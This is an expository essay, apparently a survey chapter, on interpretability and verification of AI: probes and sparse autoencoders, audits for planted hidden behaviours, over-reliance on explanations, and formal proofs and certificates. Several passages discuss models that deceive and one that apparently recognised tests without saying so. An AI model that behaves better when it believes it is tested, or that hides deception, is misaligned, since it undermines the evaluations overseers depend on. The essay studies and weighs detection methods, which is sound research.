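A linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of all the activations, was nearly perfect even on new examples. A detector that used one feature from a sparse autoencoder could not fit even the training data. A detector that used about 20 features did well on familiar kinds of example but clearly worse on new ones. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap. A probe trained on the autoencoder's reconstructions of the activations also did worse on new examples, which suggests that the autoencoder had discarded some relevant information.

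Marks disputes this interpretation, arguing that even a perfect list of a model's concepts might not produce a better detector. In his view, the experiment tested whether detectors work better on new data when they depend on only a few sensible concepts, which is a claim about classification in general, not sparse autoencoders. Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, replied that the gap was still a bad sign and that several other disappointing results had also changed his mind. The team reduced its work on sparse autoencoders. Nanda (2025) explained in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that by December 2025 the team had moved from trying to reverse-engineer whole models to work it could test on practical tasks.

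The autoencoders did help in one way, by revealing formatting differences between the harmful and harmless training examples, such as a closing bracket, that a detector could have used as a shortcut. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* found that simpler methods could do similar work.

### Findings that also appear in random networks

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found "brain activity" related to the people's emotions, because it ran many statistical tests without correcting for their number. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) warns that research on neural networks is open to similar errors.

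The paper demonstrated this by analysing a language model with random weights on 300 sentences from film reviews. Some of the model's internal patterns appeared to track whether a review was positive. If an analyst tests 600 unrelated patterns at the usual 5% level, about 30 will pass by chance, and a standard correction removes most such findings. But a probe also predicted the reviews' sentiment better than chance, although the model had learned nothing. Even a model with random weights passes on information about its input words, so a successful probe shows only that the information is present, not that the model has learned to use it.

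The remedy is to run the same analysis on a copy of the network with random weights and measure how much stronger the result is for the trained network. For probes, this comparison removed some false findings and greatly reduced the apparent size of others. Heap and colleagues' comparison of trained and random models showed that sparse autoencoders need the same control.

Interventions have a different weakness, because a network may have several ways of producing the same output. Suppose a fraud detector stores a payment's amount in both euros and dollars and can use either one. Switching off only one of them doesn't change the output, so an analyst who tests each separately could wrongly conclude that the detector ignores the amount.

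### Behaviour that nobody planted

Planted behaviours may also be unusually easy to find by examining a model's internal workings. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) instead studied behaviour that arose naturally in ordinary conversations. For example, in 26 of 30 attempts, the model Gemma 3 misread a short piece of code that picks a random number, giving the range as 2 to 9 instead of 2 to 11. When the researchers renamed the code's two inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake only once in 30 attempts, so the names had caused the error.

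Karvonen and colleagues collected many such experiments and asked another language model to predict whether each edit would change the behaviour. They gave it the conversation and, in some tests, one of three tools for reading activations, including sparse autoencoders and the description tool from the rhyming experiment. None of the tools improved its predictions. The descriptions usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but they included an explicit statement that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

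They suggest that a planted behaviour often shows up as a concept unrelated to the conversation, such as a secret word. The cause of a natural mistake is usually already in the prompt, so finding it among the activations reveals little. They also found that a language model, given only a description of the behaviour, could guess the causes in Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' four published cases, including the Russian replies. The tool may still have saved time, but those cases are weak evidence that it finds causes nobody would otherwise consider.

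The same study also provides evidence on whether a model has special access to its own reasons. The researchers trained two small models to predict how edits would change their own behaviour. A different model trained on the same examples predicted these changes just as well, so the study found no sign that either model had access to information an outside observer lacked.

### Finding a fault and ruling one out

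The case for looking inside models is strongest where their outputs cannot answer the question. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, notes that people can currently discover ways around a model's safeguards only by trying them. If they could see inside the model, they might be able to block such methods systematically. Marks compares a model that states what it believes with one that states what people want to hear. The two give the same output whenever people know the right answer and want to hear it, so those answers cannot show which kind of model people have. One person who replied to Marks doubted that this would be a problem in practice if researchers put enough effort into collecting data on which the two models would answer differently.

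Some evidence suggests that internal tools can help with such questions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' descriptions suggested that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes recognised a test without saying so. This matters because a model might behave better when it thinks it is being tested. Signs of recognition were more common in tests than in real use, and less common when the researchers made the tests more realistic. This pattern supports the measure but doesn't show how often the measure is wrong, because nobody can directly observe what the model believed.

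*Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (Nanda, 2025) argues that interpretability cannot make safeguards highly reliable without a major breakthrough, though Nanda once thought it could. Researchers may find evidence of deception inside a model, but if they find none, they may have missed it, and it is unclear how much of the model they would need to understand to be confident that it isn't deceptive. Nanda thinks tests of outputs have equally serious limits, and recommends using them alongside interpretability because the two may miss different faults. A second check adds little if it misses the same faults as the first, which is also true when one model checks another.

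The tests with planted behaviours give a rough idea of how little a clean audit can show. Suppose one model in ten has a hidden fault, and an audit finds it 58% of the time, as the best tool did in Sheshadri and colleagues' test. Even if the audit never raises a false alarm, a clean result lowers the chance of a fault only from 10% to about 4.5%. On the hardest group of models, the average success rate was 22%, so a clean result would leave the chance at about 8%. An auditor with a new model does not know which of these rates applies, or whether the model's faults resemble the planted ones.

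## Whether explanations help people catch wrong outputs

Most people who see an explanation, such as fraud analysts and doctors, have a few minutes to decide whether to accept a single output, whereas an auditor can spend days investigating one model. To test whether explanations help these people, researchers show participants a mix of correct and wrong outputs, with and without explanations, and count how many wrong ones they accept.

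### Over-reliance and complementary performance

Over-reliance means accepting a wrong output, and under-reliance means rejecting a correct one. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) measures over-reliance as the share of a system's wrong outputs that people accept.

Suppose an analyst working alone judges 80 of 100 payments correctly, and a detector is right about 85 of them. If she accepts every output, her accuracy rises to 85%, even though she accepts all 15 of the detector's mistakes, an over-reliance of 100%. So when people do better with an explained system than alone, the explanations may only have led them to trust a system that was better at the task than they were. Complementary performance is a stricter standard: the person and the system together must do better than either does alone. To meet it,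 the analyst would have to judge more than 85 payments correctly, which she can do only by rejecting some of the detector's mistakes.

Researchers also use the term "appropriate reliance", which has two meanings. Often it means accepting right outputs and rejecting wrong ones. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, object that this definition makes good judgement depend on luck. Suppose two loan applicants have identical records and the system predicts that both will repay. If only one does, accepting the prediction was appropriate for that applicant and inappropriate for the other, although nobody could have told them apart. Fok and Weld instead call reliance appropriate if people follow the system when they should expect it to do better than they would. This is a fairer way to judge people, but researchers mostly count how often people accept wrong outputs, which is easier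 to measure.

### Explanations that let people check the answer

Fok and Weld argue that an explanation helps a decision maker only so far as it lets her verify the system's answer. In their main example, a system says that there is a way through a maze, and a person has to decide whether to believe it. Without an explanation, she must either trust the system or solve the maze herself. If the system also draws its path, she can check whether the path crosses a wall. Like a certificate in mathematics, the path makes an answer that was hard to find quick to check. However, a path that crosses a wall does not prove that the maze has no way through, since there may be another route.

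Such explanations can make even a poor system useful. Fok and Weld imagine a person who is right 80% of the time alone, and a system that is right only 10% of the time but whose right answers she can always recognise. She accepts those and works out the rest herself, so her expected accuracy is

0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.82.

Most explanations do not allow this kind of check. If an explanation shows that the late hour raised a payment's fraud score, the analyst learns something about the detector but not whether a thief made the payment. Fok and Weld give the example of a system that classifies a film review as positive and highlights the phrases that led it to do so. Those phrases may be full of praise even if the reviewer concludes that the film was terrible. By contrast, a highlighted sentence from a trusted encyclopedia can let a reader check an answer about where Albert Einstein was born.

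On this view, whether an explanation is faithful matters little for a single decision. A valid path proves the maze has an exit, even if the system reached its answer another way. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) similarly complain in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* that the effort to explain opaque models has drawn attention away from checking their outputs.

Fok and Weld support their thesis with a table of 29 entries from published studies, each for one task and one kind of explanation. By their classification, the explanations allowed verification in five entries, which involved solving mazes or answering various kinds of question, and all five showed complementary performance. In 21 other entries, including one on fraud detection, the explanations did not allow verification and there was no complementary performance. The remaining three were unclear because people also achieved complementary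 performance when they saw only the system's answers and confidence.

If we leave out the unclear entries, a split this clean would arise by chance only about once in 66,000 times. A bigger concern is that Fok and Weld sorted the studies themselves, knowing the results. They also say that verifiability is a matter of degree, and that a path drawn nine-tenths of the way to the exit would probably still help, so a borderline study could be classified in whichever way fits its result. The split would be more convincing if people who had not seen the results had sorted the studies.

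The thesis makes predictions that could turn out to be false. Suppose a person has to find the nearest of three exits in a maze, and an AI recommends one. Fok and Weld predict that showing the shortest path to each exit will produce complementary performance, but that showing only the shortest path to the recommended exit will not, because the person would still have to work out the other two distances. They had not tested this. They also limit the thesis to decisions about single cases and exclude debugging and auditing, so it does not conflict with the discovery that an X-ray model was matching scans by their printed text.

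### The effort of checking a maze

The maze entry in the table comes from Vasconcelos and colleagues, who ran five experiments with 731 people. Each maze had four possible exits, only one of them real, and a simulated AI system suggested one. The system was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people scored alone in a pilot. Some participants saw only the suggestion, and others also saw the path highlighted on the maze. Whenever the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall.

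The highlighted path made no clear difference to over-reliance in small and medium mazes, but it reduced over-reliance in large ones. Vasconcelos and colleagues attribute this to how much effort the path saves. In a small maze, checking the path takes about as much effort as solving the maze. Solving a maze of 50 by 50 squares alone is so much work that many people accept the suggestion without checking it, but the highlighted path lets them check it in a few seconds.

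In another experiment, people who got the path as a list of written steps ("left, up, right") accepted more wrong suggestions than people who saw the path highlighted, and about as many as people who had no explanation. The list and the highlighted path contained the same information, so the difference came from how much effort each took to use. Another 15 people saw the path turn blue after it crossed a wall, and none of them accepted a wrong suggestion. That group was very small, but the result suggests that people rarely follow a system when they can plainly see that it is wrong. Raising the reward for each correct answer from 1 cent to 50 cents also reduced over-reliance.

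These experiments are good evidence that explanations can help when they make checking easy. But the researchers built the explanations so that every wrong suggestion came with a visible mistake. There is no such guarantee with a fraud detector, whose explanation of a wrong output may look just as sensible as its explanation of a right one.

### Clinicians and a biased model

The best-known medical experiment used a model whose mistakes were much harder to see. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) gave 457 hospital clinicians short descriptions of patients struggling to breathe, with test results and chest X-rays. The clinicians judged how likely it was that each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. They saw two cases without AI and then six with a model's predictions. For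 three of the six, the researchers used a deliberately biased model. About half the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw explanations.

The explanations were heat maps on the X-rays. One of the biased models predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for any patient aged 80 or over, according to Malcom and Smith's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, an article from the researchers' university. The model's heat maps highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density, so a careful reader could in principle have used them to spot the model's reliance on age.

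Clinicians working alone were right 73.0% of the time. The table gives the change from that figure in percentage points:

| Model | Predictions only | With heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heat maps recovered only about 2 of the 11 points of accuracy lost to the biased model, and the gain was not statistically significant. Its 95% interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2 points, so heat maps may have helped somewhat, but they are unlikely to have let clinicians recognize the bias and recover their original accuracy.

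The result fits Fok and Weld's thesis. A heat map over the bones might show that the model was using something irrelevant, but it could not show whether the patient had pneumonia. To benefit from the heat map, a clinician had to notice the odd location, work out what it meant, set the prediction aside and diagnose the patient without help. In the earlier study of planted shortcuts, people who had not been warned about shortcuts also failed to reject the faulty models.

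Some other medical studies had similar results. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with a model's predictions, and 88.5% when they also saw heat maps, but the gain from adding heat maps was not significant. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, another review, cites a study in which explanations helped clinicians accept right recommendations and reject wrong ones. It also found that clinicians sometimes relied too much on the model when they found the explanations highly reassuring or were short of time.

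Experience only partly protects people from accepting wrong outputs. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The researchers had made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, so the drop may be larger than in ordinary practice.

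### What happens across many experiments

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. Showing people explanations made no significant difference. This is consistent with Fok and Weld, because an average over all explanations would show little effect if few of them let people verify the AI's output.

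Whether the person or the AI was better at the task made a much larger difference. In one study that Vaccaro and colleagues discuss, people identified birds correctly 81% of the time and the AI 73%, and together they reached 90%. When the task was detecting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time and the AI again 73%, and together they reached 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the system. If so, human review works least well where the system is much better than the reviewer, which is also where companies have most reason to use the system.

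Newer AI has not clearly changed this pattern. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a 2026 randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which AI improved clinicians' diagnoses compared with conventional resources. Clinicians and AI together were not shown to be better than the AI alone.

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, think the way the experiments were run partly explains the poor results. They reviewed the 74 papers behind the combined analysis and found that only ten included conditions in which people learned the right answer after each case. The typical participant did about 30 cases in one session, without practice, and never found out which of the system's answers had been wrong.

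When people saw explanations but got no such feedback, they and the AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.31 standard deviations. When they had both explanations and feedback, they did better by 0.30. Feedback made little difference without explanations. This suggests that explanations can also help in a way that doesn't require anyone to verify the answer at hand. An analyst who has seen how past cases turned out might learn that the detector is usually wrong when the main reason listed is a new device.

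The evidence for this is still weak. The positive figure comes from only 24 measurements, and its 95% interval, from −0.18 to 0.48, includes zero. None of the experiments varied whether people got feedback, so the ones that provided it may have differed in other ways. Berger and colleagues accept that their result is only a correlation. Giving feedback also requires knowing the right answers, though a bank could train its analysts on old payments that investigators have already resolved.

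### Answers that come with sources

Language models can support an answer with documents for the user to check, which seem much closer to the maze than a heat map does. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. They used CORA, an assistant that searches medical guidelines, textbooks and case reports, then answers with citations. Forty-six dermatology physicians each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. They answered each question alone before seeing CORA's answer and its sources. They then judged whether each source supported CORA's answer, and could change their own answer.

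Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. What they did when they and CORA disagreed depended heavily on whether they thought that a source supported CORA:

| | At least one source seemed to support CORA | No source seemed to support CORA |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor wrong, CORA right: switched to CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
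| Doctor right, CORA wrong: kept own answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

It was reasonable for doctors to give weight to the sources, because CORA was right 92.9% of the time when most of the doctors who rated a question found a supporting source, compared with 65.8% when they did not. But unlike a valid path through a maze, a supporting source does not prove that the answer is right. When a source seemed to support a wrong answer, doctors gave up their own right answer in 15 of 23 cases.

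Twenty-three cases are too few for a precise estimate, and the cause is uncertain. The doctors judged whether a source was supportive, so those CORA had already persuaded may have rated its sources more generously. Nobody saw CORA's answers without sources, so the study can't show how much of the improvement came from the sources and how much from the answers.

The counts also show no complementary performance. The doctors were initially wrong in 215 of their 736 decisions, and CORA was right in 171 of those. They were initially right in the other 521, and CORA was right in all but 48 of those. CORA was therefore right in 171 + 473 = 644 decisions, or 87.5%, and the doctors would have scored higher by accepting every answer it gave.

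### Arguments for and against an answer

Often the only support for a language model's answer is more text from a language model. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, asked people who had finished high school to judge whether a model's answers to hard problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam were correct. The participants knew enough to follow an explanation, but mostly not enough to solve the problems. Each of the five groups had 25 people. Each person saw eight answers, four of them wrong, and earned a bonus for every correct judgement.

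| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| An argument that the answer was right | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning and one-sided arguments persuade people whether or not the answer is right, and that only arguments on both sides help people tell the difference. The results support this less clearly than Palod and colleagues suggest. People who saw the full reasoning accepted more right answers than people who saw only the answer, and no more wrong ones. They judged correctly 60.4% of the time, the same as people who saw arguments on both sides. Both groups did only a little better than people who saw only the answer, who judged correctly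 53.8% of the time.

Readers accepted wrong answers least often when they saw arguments both for and against the answer. But each group had only about 100 wrong answers, so the gap between 54.2% and 46.9% is about seven judgements, which could easily be chance. The approach is worth a larger test, because an argument against the answer can direct a reader to the step most worth checking.

People were also poor judges of which explanations helped them. They were most likely to say that the one-sided argument helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer (83.0% of responses), although a different model had written that argument afterwards. The full reasoning got the lowest rating, at 56.5%. When people found the full reasoning helpful, they accepted 86.7% of the answers and judged 55.8% correctly, compared with 66.7% judged correctly when they found it unhelpful. A company that chose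 explanations by asking users which they liked could therefore end up with more persuasive explanations instead of more useful ones.

### A score for how well justifications expose errors

Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, propose directly measuring how well a model's justifications let a reader tell its right answers from its wrong ones. They call this property error verifiability.

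Counting correct judgements would give a high score to a rater who accepts every answer from a mostly accurate model. Zhu and colleagues therefore have raters judge each answer both without and with its justification. They sort the answers into four groups, by whether the answer was right and whether the rater judged it correctly without the justification. The score is the share of correct judgements with the justification, averaged over the four groups. A rater who accepts everything gets 100% in the two groups of right answers and 0% in the two groups of wrong answers, for a score of 0.5.

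For Tulu 3.1, a small open-weight model, the shares on grade-school maths problems were as follows:

| | Judged correctly without the justification | Judged wrongly without it |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 95% | 83% |
| Wrong answers | 83% | 42% |

The average is about 0.76. The weakest group contains wrong answers that had fooled the raters at first, and the raters still accepted more than half of them after reading the justification.

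Zhu and colleagues produced all these scores using three small commercial language models as raters. Their only comparison with people was a separate study in which 19 university students judged answers to 40 competition maths problems. The students were correct 83.6% of the time when they saw only the answer and 80.9% when they also saw the justification. Each student judged eight answers with a justification and eight without, so the difference is about four judgements out of 152. The justifications did not appear to help, but the difference is too small to show that they did harm. The students had passed a maths test to take part and could often work out the answer themselves, so a justification had less to add.

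The language models agreed with the students only moderately. To get the closest match, Zhu and colleagues let the models reason step by step when judging an answer given alone, but made them judge immediately when the answer came with a justification. The scores are therefore a reasonable way to compare many justifications, but weaker evidence of how doctors or bank analysts would respond.

Across seven models and five sets of maths and factual questions, the more accurate models tended to score lower on how checkable their justifications were, mainly because raters missed more of their wrong answers. Training on preferences may contribute to this. After Tulu's developers trained it to produce preferred responses, raters caught 60% of its initially convincing errors on the grade-school problems, down from 72%. Zhu and colleagues suggest that this training makes wrong answers sound more fluent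 and removes clues that they are wrong.

Another possible reason is that stronger models get the easy questions right, so their remaining mistakes are on harder questions, where any reader would struggle. Sorting the answers by the raters' first judgement corrects for some of this difference in difficulty, but probably not all. Even so, a company can't assume that a more accurate model's remaining mistakes will be easier to catch.

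Rewriting the justifications in a simpler or more structured style did not reliably help. Adding expressions of doubt where the model was least confident did not reliably help either, because the models' confidence was often a poor guide to whether they were wrong. Two methods that added information from outside the original justification did work.

For maths, Zhu and colleagues tested three models, including Tulu. For all three, Tulu compared each answer with several alternative answers to the same question, then rewrote the justification to point out where they disagreed. This raised all three models' scores by 0.02 to 0.08. Among Tulu's most convincing errors, the 42% group, the share that raters caught rose to 61%. The same method did not reliably help with factual questions, and it lowered Tulu's score by 0.07 on a set about common misconceptions. Like semantic entropy, the method depends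 on answers disagreeing, so it is of little use when a model repeats the same misconception every time.

For factual questions, a stronger model checked each claim in the justification, and the rewritten version marked the claims that the stronger model found false or could not verify. This raised the score by 0.03 to 0.09. The improvement came from the check, which was not part of the original model's explanation. A reader who relies on the marks is trusting the stronger model, which may share some of the original model's errors.

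## Verifying outputs and systems instead of explaining them

Some checks require less trust than asking a stronger model to mark the doubtful claims in an answer. People call an AI system "verifiable" when its answers come with certificates, when there is a proof that it has a stated property, when cryptography shows which model produced an output, when it makes extra predictions that people can check, or when tests have measured its performance. These give very different guarantees, and a system can have one without the others.

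### Answers that come with a certificate

A certificate, like the path through a maze, is extra information that makes an answer quick to check. *Program Correctness through Self-Certification* gives the example of sorting. Suppose a program sorts payments of €30, €10 and €20 and outputs 10, 20, 30. If we checked only that the numbers were in order, a faulty program that output 10, 10, 10 would pass. So the program also outputs the certificate 2, 3, 1, which gives each number's position in the original list. A small program called a validator then checks that the output is in order, that each number matches the payment at the listed position, and that no position appears twice.

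Write x for the input, y for the output, w for the certificate and V for the validator. The validator is sound if, for every x, y and w,

V(x, y, w) = true implies that y is a correct output for x.

A wrong output can then never pass, whatever certificate a faulty or malicious program supplies, so nobody needs to know how the program found its answer. A failed check doesn't prove that the output is wrong, since the program may have sorted the list correctly but made a mistake in the certificate.

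This approach can also save a lot of work. One team proved the correctness of a 1,000-line part of a compiler, the software that translates programs into a form computers can run. The proof took about 10,000 lines and more than a year of expert effort. Making a similar part issue a certificate with each translation took one person three weeks and 200 extra lines. The proof covers every possible translation, but the certificates guarantee only those that somebody runs and checks.

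One answer to a question can be much easier to certify than the opposite answer. If a courier asks whether any route through a road network visits every town exactly once, a system can certify "yes" by giving the route, but nobody knows a kind of short certificate for "no" that works for every network. For other questions, "no" can be easy to certify. To show that a maze has no way through, a system could shade an area that contains the start but not the exit, and a person could check that walls enclose it.

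*Certificates in AI* (Barrett, Henzinger and Seshia, 2026) uses the term "certifiable machine learning" for AI systems that supply certificates along with their results. These systems can learn in any way, with or without labels, because validation doesn't depend on how they were trained.

### A proof about four-dimensional spheres

A mathematical proof certifies a theorem, but experts can take months to check a long proof written for people. Lean is a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. A small program called the kernel confirms that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that writing such proofs is one of the best uses for language models, because their mistakes do no harm. The kernel rejects any false step, and the model has to try again.

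In December 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated disproof of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. The surface of a ball is a two-dimensional sphere, and the conjecture concerns the four-dimensional version. It was that any smooth four-dimensional space that matches the standard sphere continuously also matches it smoothly, without creases. One exception disproves this, and the proof checker Lean has accepted a proof that one exists.

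A mathematician can therefore know that the conjecture is false without understanding how the model found the exception, or even following the proof. She has to trust the kernel and check that the Lean statement correctly expresses the conjecture. The guarantee covers only that statement. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) points out that OpenAI's papers also conclude that there are infinitely many such spaces, whereas the Lean proof concerns one.

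The papers reach the result by two routes, and only one has a Lean proof. In *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*, Morrison (2026) welcomes the other route, which uses tools Morrison helped invent. But Morrison jokes that without a Lean proof "maybe it is nonsense", and has begun writing one and invited others to work on it with their AI systems.

### Proving that software cannot crash

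A proof can also cover everything a program might do, instead of one answer. Suppose a program copies the last four characters of a record, starting at position n − 3, where n is the record's length. If n is 2, it starts at position −1, outside the record, and may crash. If the program first rejects any record with fewer than four characters, then n − 3 is at least 1, so the program always starts inside the record. This argument covers every possible record, which no number of tests could do.

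Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes using this kind of reasoning on 123 open-source libraries, collections of code that other programs reuse. The libraries already had fuzz tests, which feed a program vast numbers of varied inputs to find any that make it fail. Anthropic and its partner Theorem turned what the tests checked for into statements to prove. Claude wrote the proofs, and the kernel of Rocq, a proof checker similar to Lean, checked them. The work took a few weeks, and Keles's *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (2026) reports that it took a billion lines of Rocq. Claude also patched bugs it found along the way.

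According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the guarantee covers 239 entry points, the places where the tests feed data into the code. For any input under 64 MB, the program will finish normally, without crashing, misusing memory or failing a check its programmers wrote into it. The number of possible inputs under 64 MB has more than 150 million digits.

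The proofs assume that the program does one thing at a time and runs with a fixed amount of memory on a mathematical model of Linux and a RISC-V chip. They do not cover other entry points, or a real computer that behaves differently from the model. They also do not rule out most kinds of wrong output. For example, a currency converter could return zero for every amount without ever crashing. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) notes that logic bugs, in which software breaks an unwritten rule about how it should work, rarely cause the failures that automated tools detect.

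Proofs can cover more demanding properties if someone writes those properties down. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes how AI agents at Google DeepMind proved security properties of the code behind the messaging app Signal. One is forward secrecy, meaning that someone who steals a key today cannot use it to read earlier messages. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof in Lean. People do not have to read the proof, but they do have to trust about 26,000 lines that state the properties and describe how the processor behaves. A mistake in one of those lines could make the whole proof irrelevant.

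### Proving properties of a neural network

A trained network is also a program, so people can try to prove that it has certain properties. Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues (2025) list safety, which means that predictions never violate a specification, and robustness to variations in the input. A property usually combines a range of inputs with a condition on the outputs. For a fraud detector, the property might be that no payment under €20 at the customer's usual supermarket triggers an alarm.

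Exact proofs are difficult because of the number of cases. In a common design, each artificial neuron passes on its result if it is positive and otherwise outputs zero. A proof may have to consider both possibilities for every neuron, which means up to 2ⁿ combinations for n neurons, or about a thousand trillion for 50 neurons.

A faster method tracks only the range of values that each neuron can produce. Suppose two neurons both output the payment's amount, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and the network subtracts one from the other. The result is always 0. But the two ranges alone allow anything from −1 to 1, so the method cannot prove that the result stays below 0.5. It therefore fails to verify some networks that obey the rule, though it never verifies one that breaks it. Practical tools combine range tracking with splitting into cases, and are designed to split as little as possible.

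In *On AI Verification in Open RAN* (2025), a paper on AI in mobile networks, Soundrarajan, Fiandrino and colleagues conclude that methods which cover every input in a range are very effective but scale poorly. Probabilistic methods can handle larger neural networks but are not sound, so they may approve a network that breaks the rule. Verification is harder still for an AI agent that controls equipment, because each decision affects the agent's next input, and the difficulty grows exponentially with the number of steps. The software described earlier, which proves which features can vary without changing an output, gives useful results on networks with hundreds of thousands of activations. A large language model has far more, and nobody has a formula for the properties users most want, such as never giving false medical advice.

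Even a perfect verification tool could prove only how a fraud detector responds to payment records, not how often it is right. Two payments can have identical records even though a thief made one and the cardholder made the other. The detector must give both the same output, and nothing inside the network determines which payment was fraudulent. To establish how accurate the detector is, we need to know who made the payments.

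### Proof of which model produced an output

A bank that buys fraud scores from another company might worry that the company is secretly running a cheaper model than the one the bank tested. Cryptography can rule this out. The company publishes a commitment, a short code computed from the model's weights that it cannot later match to different weights. With each score, it sends a proof that the committed model gives that score for that payment.

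The bank can check such a proof with much less work than running the model. A simple method by the computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds shows how checking a calculation can be cheaper than repeating it. Much of the work in a neural network consists of multiplying tables of numbers, called matrices. Suppose the company claims that A × B = C. The bank picks a random column r of zeros and ones and checks whether

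A(Br) = Cr.

This only requires multiplying matrices by a single column, which is far quicker than multiplying two large matrices together.

For example, let A have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the company claims that the last number is 51. The columns (0, 1) and (1, 1) expose the error, while (0, 0) and (1, 0) do not, so a random column catches it half the time. For any wrong product, the chance of catching the error is at least a half, so the chance that 20 random columns all miss it is less than one in a million.

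In this simple version, the bank has to see the model's weights. *Program Correctness through Self-Certification* also describes zero-knowledge proofs, which remove that requirement. They convince the checker that a claim is almost certainly true without revealing why, so the company can prove that it ran the promised model while keeping the weights secret.

None of this makes the score right. If the model classes a train ticket bought with a stolen card as honest, the proof will show only that the promised model made that mistake. The web article *verifiability is not truth* therefore advises companies to claim that their systems are auditable, not that their outputs are true. Knowing which model ran still matters, because the bank's own test results apply only to the model it tested. projectvail's *Building a Vocabulary for AI Assurance* similarly argues that there is little sense in asking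 why a model gave an output unless the model did give it.

In 2021 Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proposed a related method that does check accuracy, called interactive proofs for machine learning. A customer questions an untrusted company about a model it has trained, to confirm that the model is nearly as accurate as the best one in a stated class. She can estimate the model's error rate from a modest labelled sample. Showing that no other model in the class would do much better is harder, and the company's answers can help with that. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that for some classes the customer needs far fewer labelled examples than training does, but for others she needs nearly as many. She always needs some labels, and the guarantee covers average accuracy, not any particular output.

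### Extra predictions that people can check

Some outputs have no certificate, and no one can look up the right answer in time. For these, Patil and Heinrichs (2022), in *Verifiability as a Complement to AI Explainability*, propose having the system also predict things people can check. In their example, a network predicts from a brain scan whether the patient has Alzheimer's disease. It also predicts the patient's age and sex, which the doctor knows but the system was not told. They argue that getting the age and sex right "in a way" verifies the diagnosis.

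They think a low error rate is not enough, because AI systems sometimes make mistakes no person would make. One network mistook a stop sign with a few small black and white patches for a 45 speed limit sign. They doubt that explanations can solve this, since they expect the most capable systems to become too complex for anyone to understand. Extra predictions would at least give the user a way to notice that something has gone wrong in a particular case.

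Patil and Heinrichs accept that a system could get every prediction wrong, but argue that this would be very unlikely if the predictions were somewhat independent. This is true, but it doesn't support the conclusion they need. The doctor already knows that the age and sex are right, and wants to know how often the diagnosis is wrong in such cases. If the errors are fully independent, a correct age or sex is no evidence about the diagnosis.

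Suppose the system examines 1,000 patients and gets 100 diagnoses wrong. If it predicts sex correctly for 95% of patients whether or not the diagnosis is right, it does so for 95 of the wrongly diagnosed patients and 855 of the others. Among those 950 patients, 10% of the diagnoses are wrong, exactly as before. Now suppose it predicts sex correctly for 855 of the 900 rightly diagnosed patients but only 50 of the 100 wrongly diagnosed ones:

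| Prediction of sex | Wrong diagnoses | Right diagnoses | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 50 | 855 | 5.5% |
| Wrong | 50 | 45 | 52.6% |

The method works only to the extent that errors in the different predictions occur together. When they do, a wrong prediction of sex is a strong warning, and a right one is mildly reassuring. Errors could plausibly occur together for some faults, such as a blurred scan, which could spoil all the predictions because the proposed design bases them on a single shared representation of the scan.

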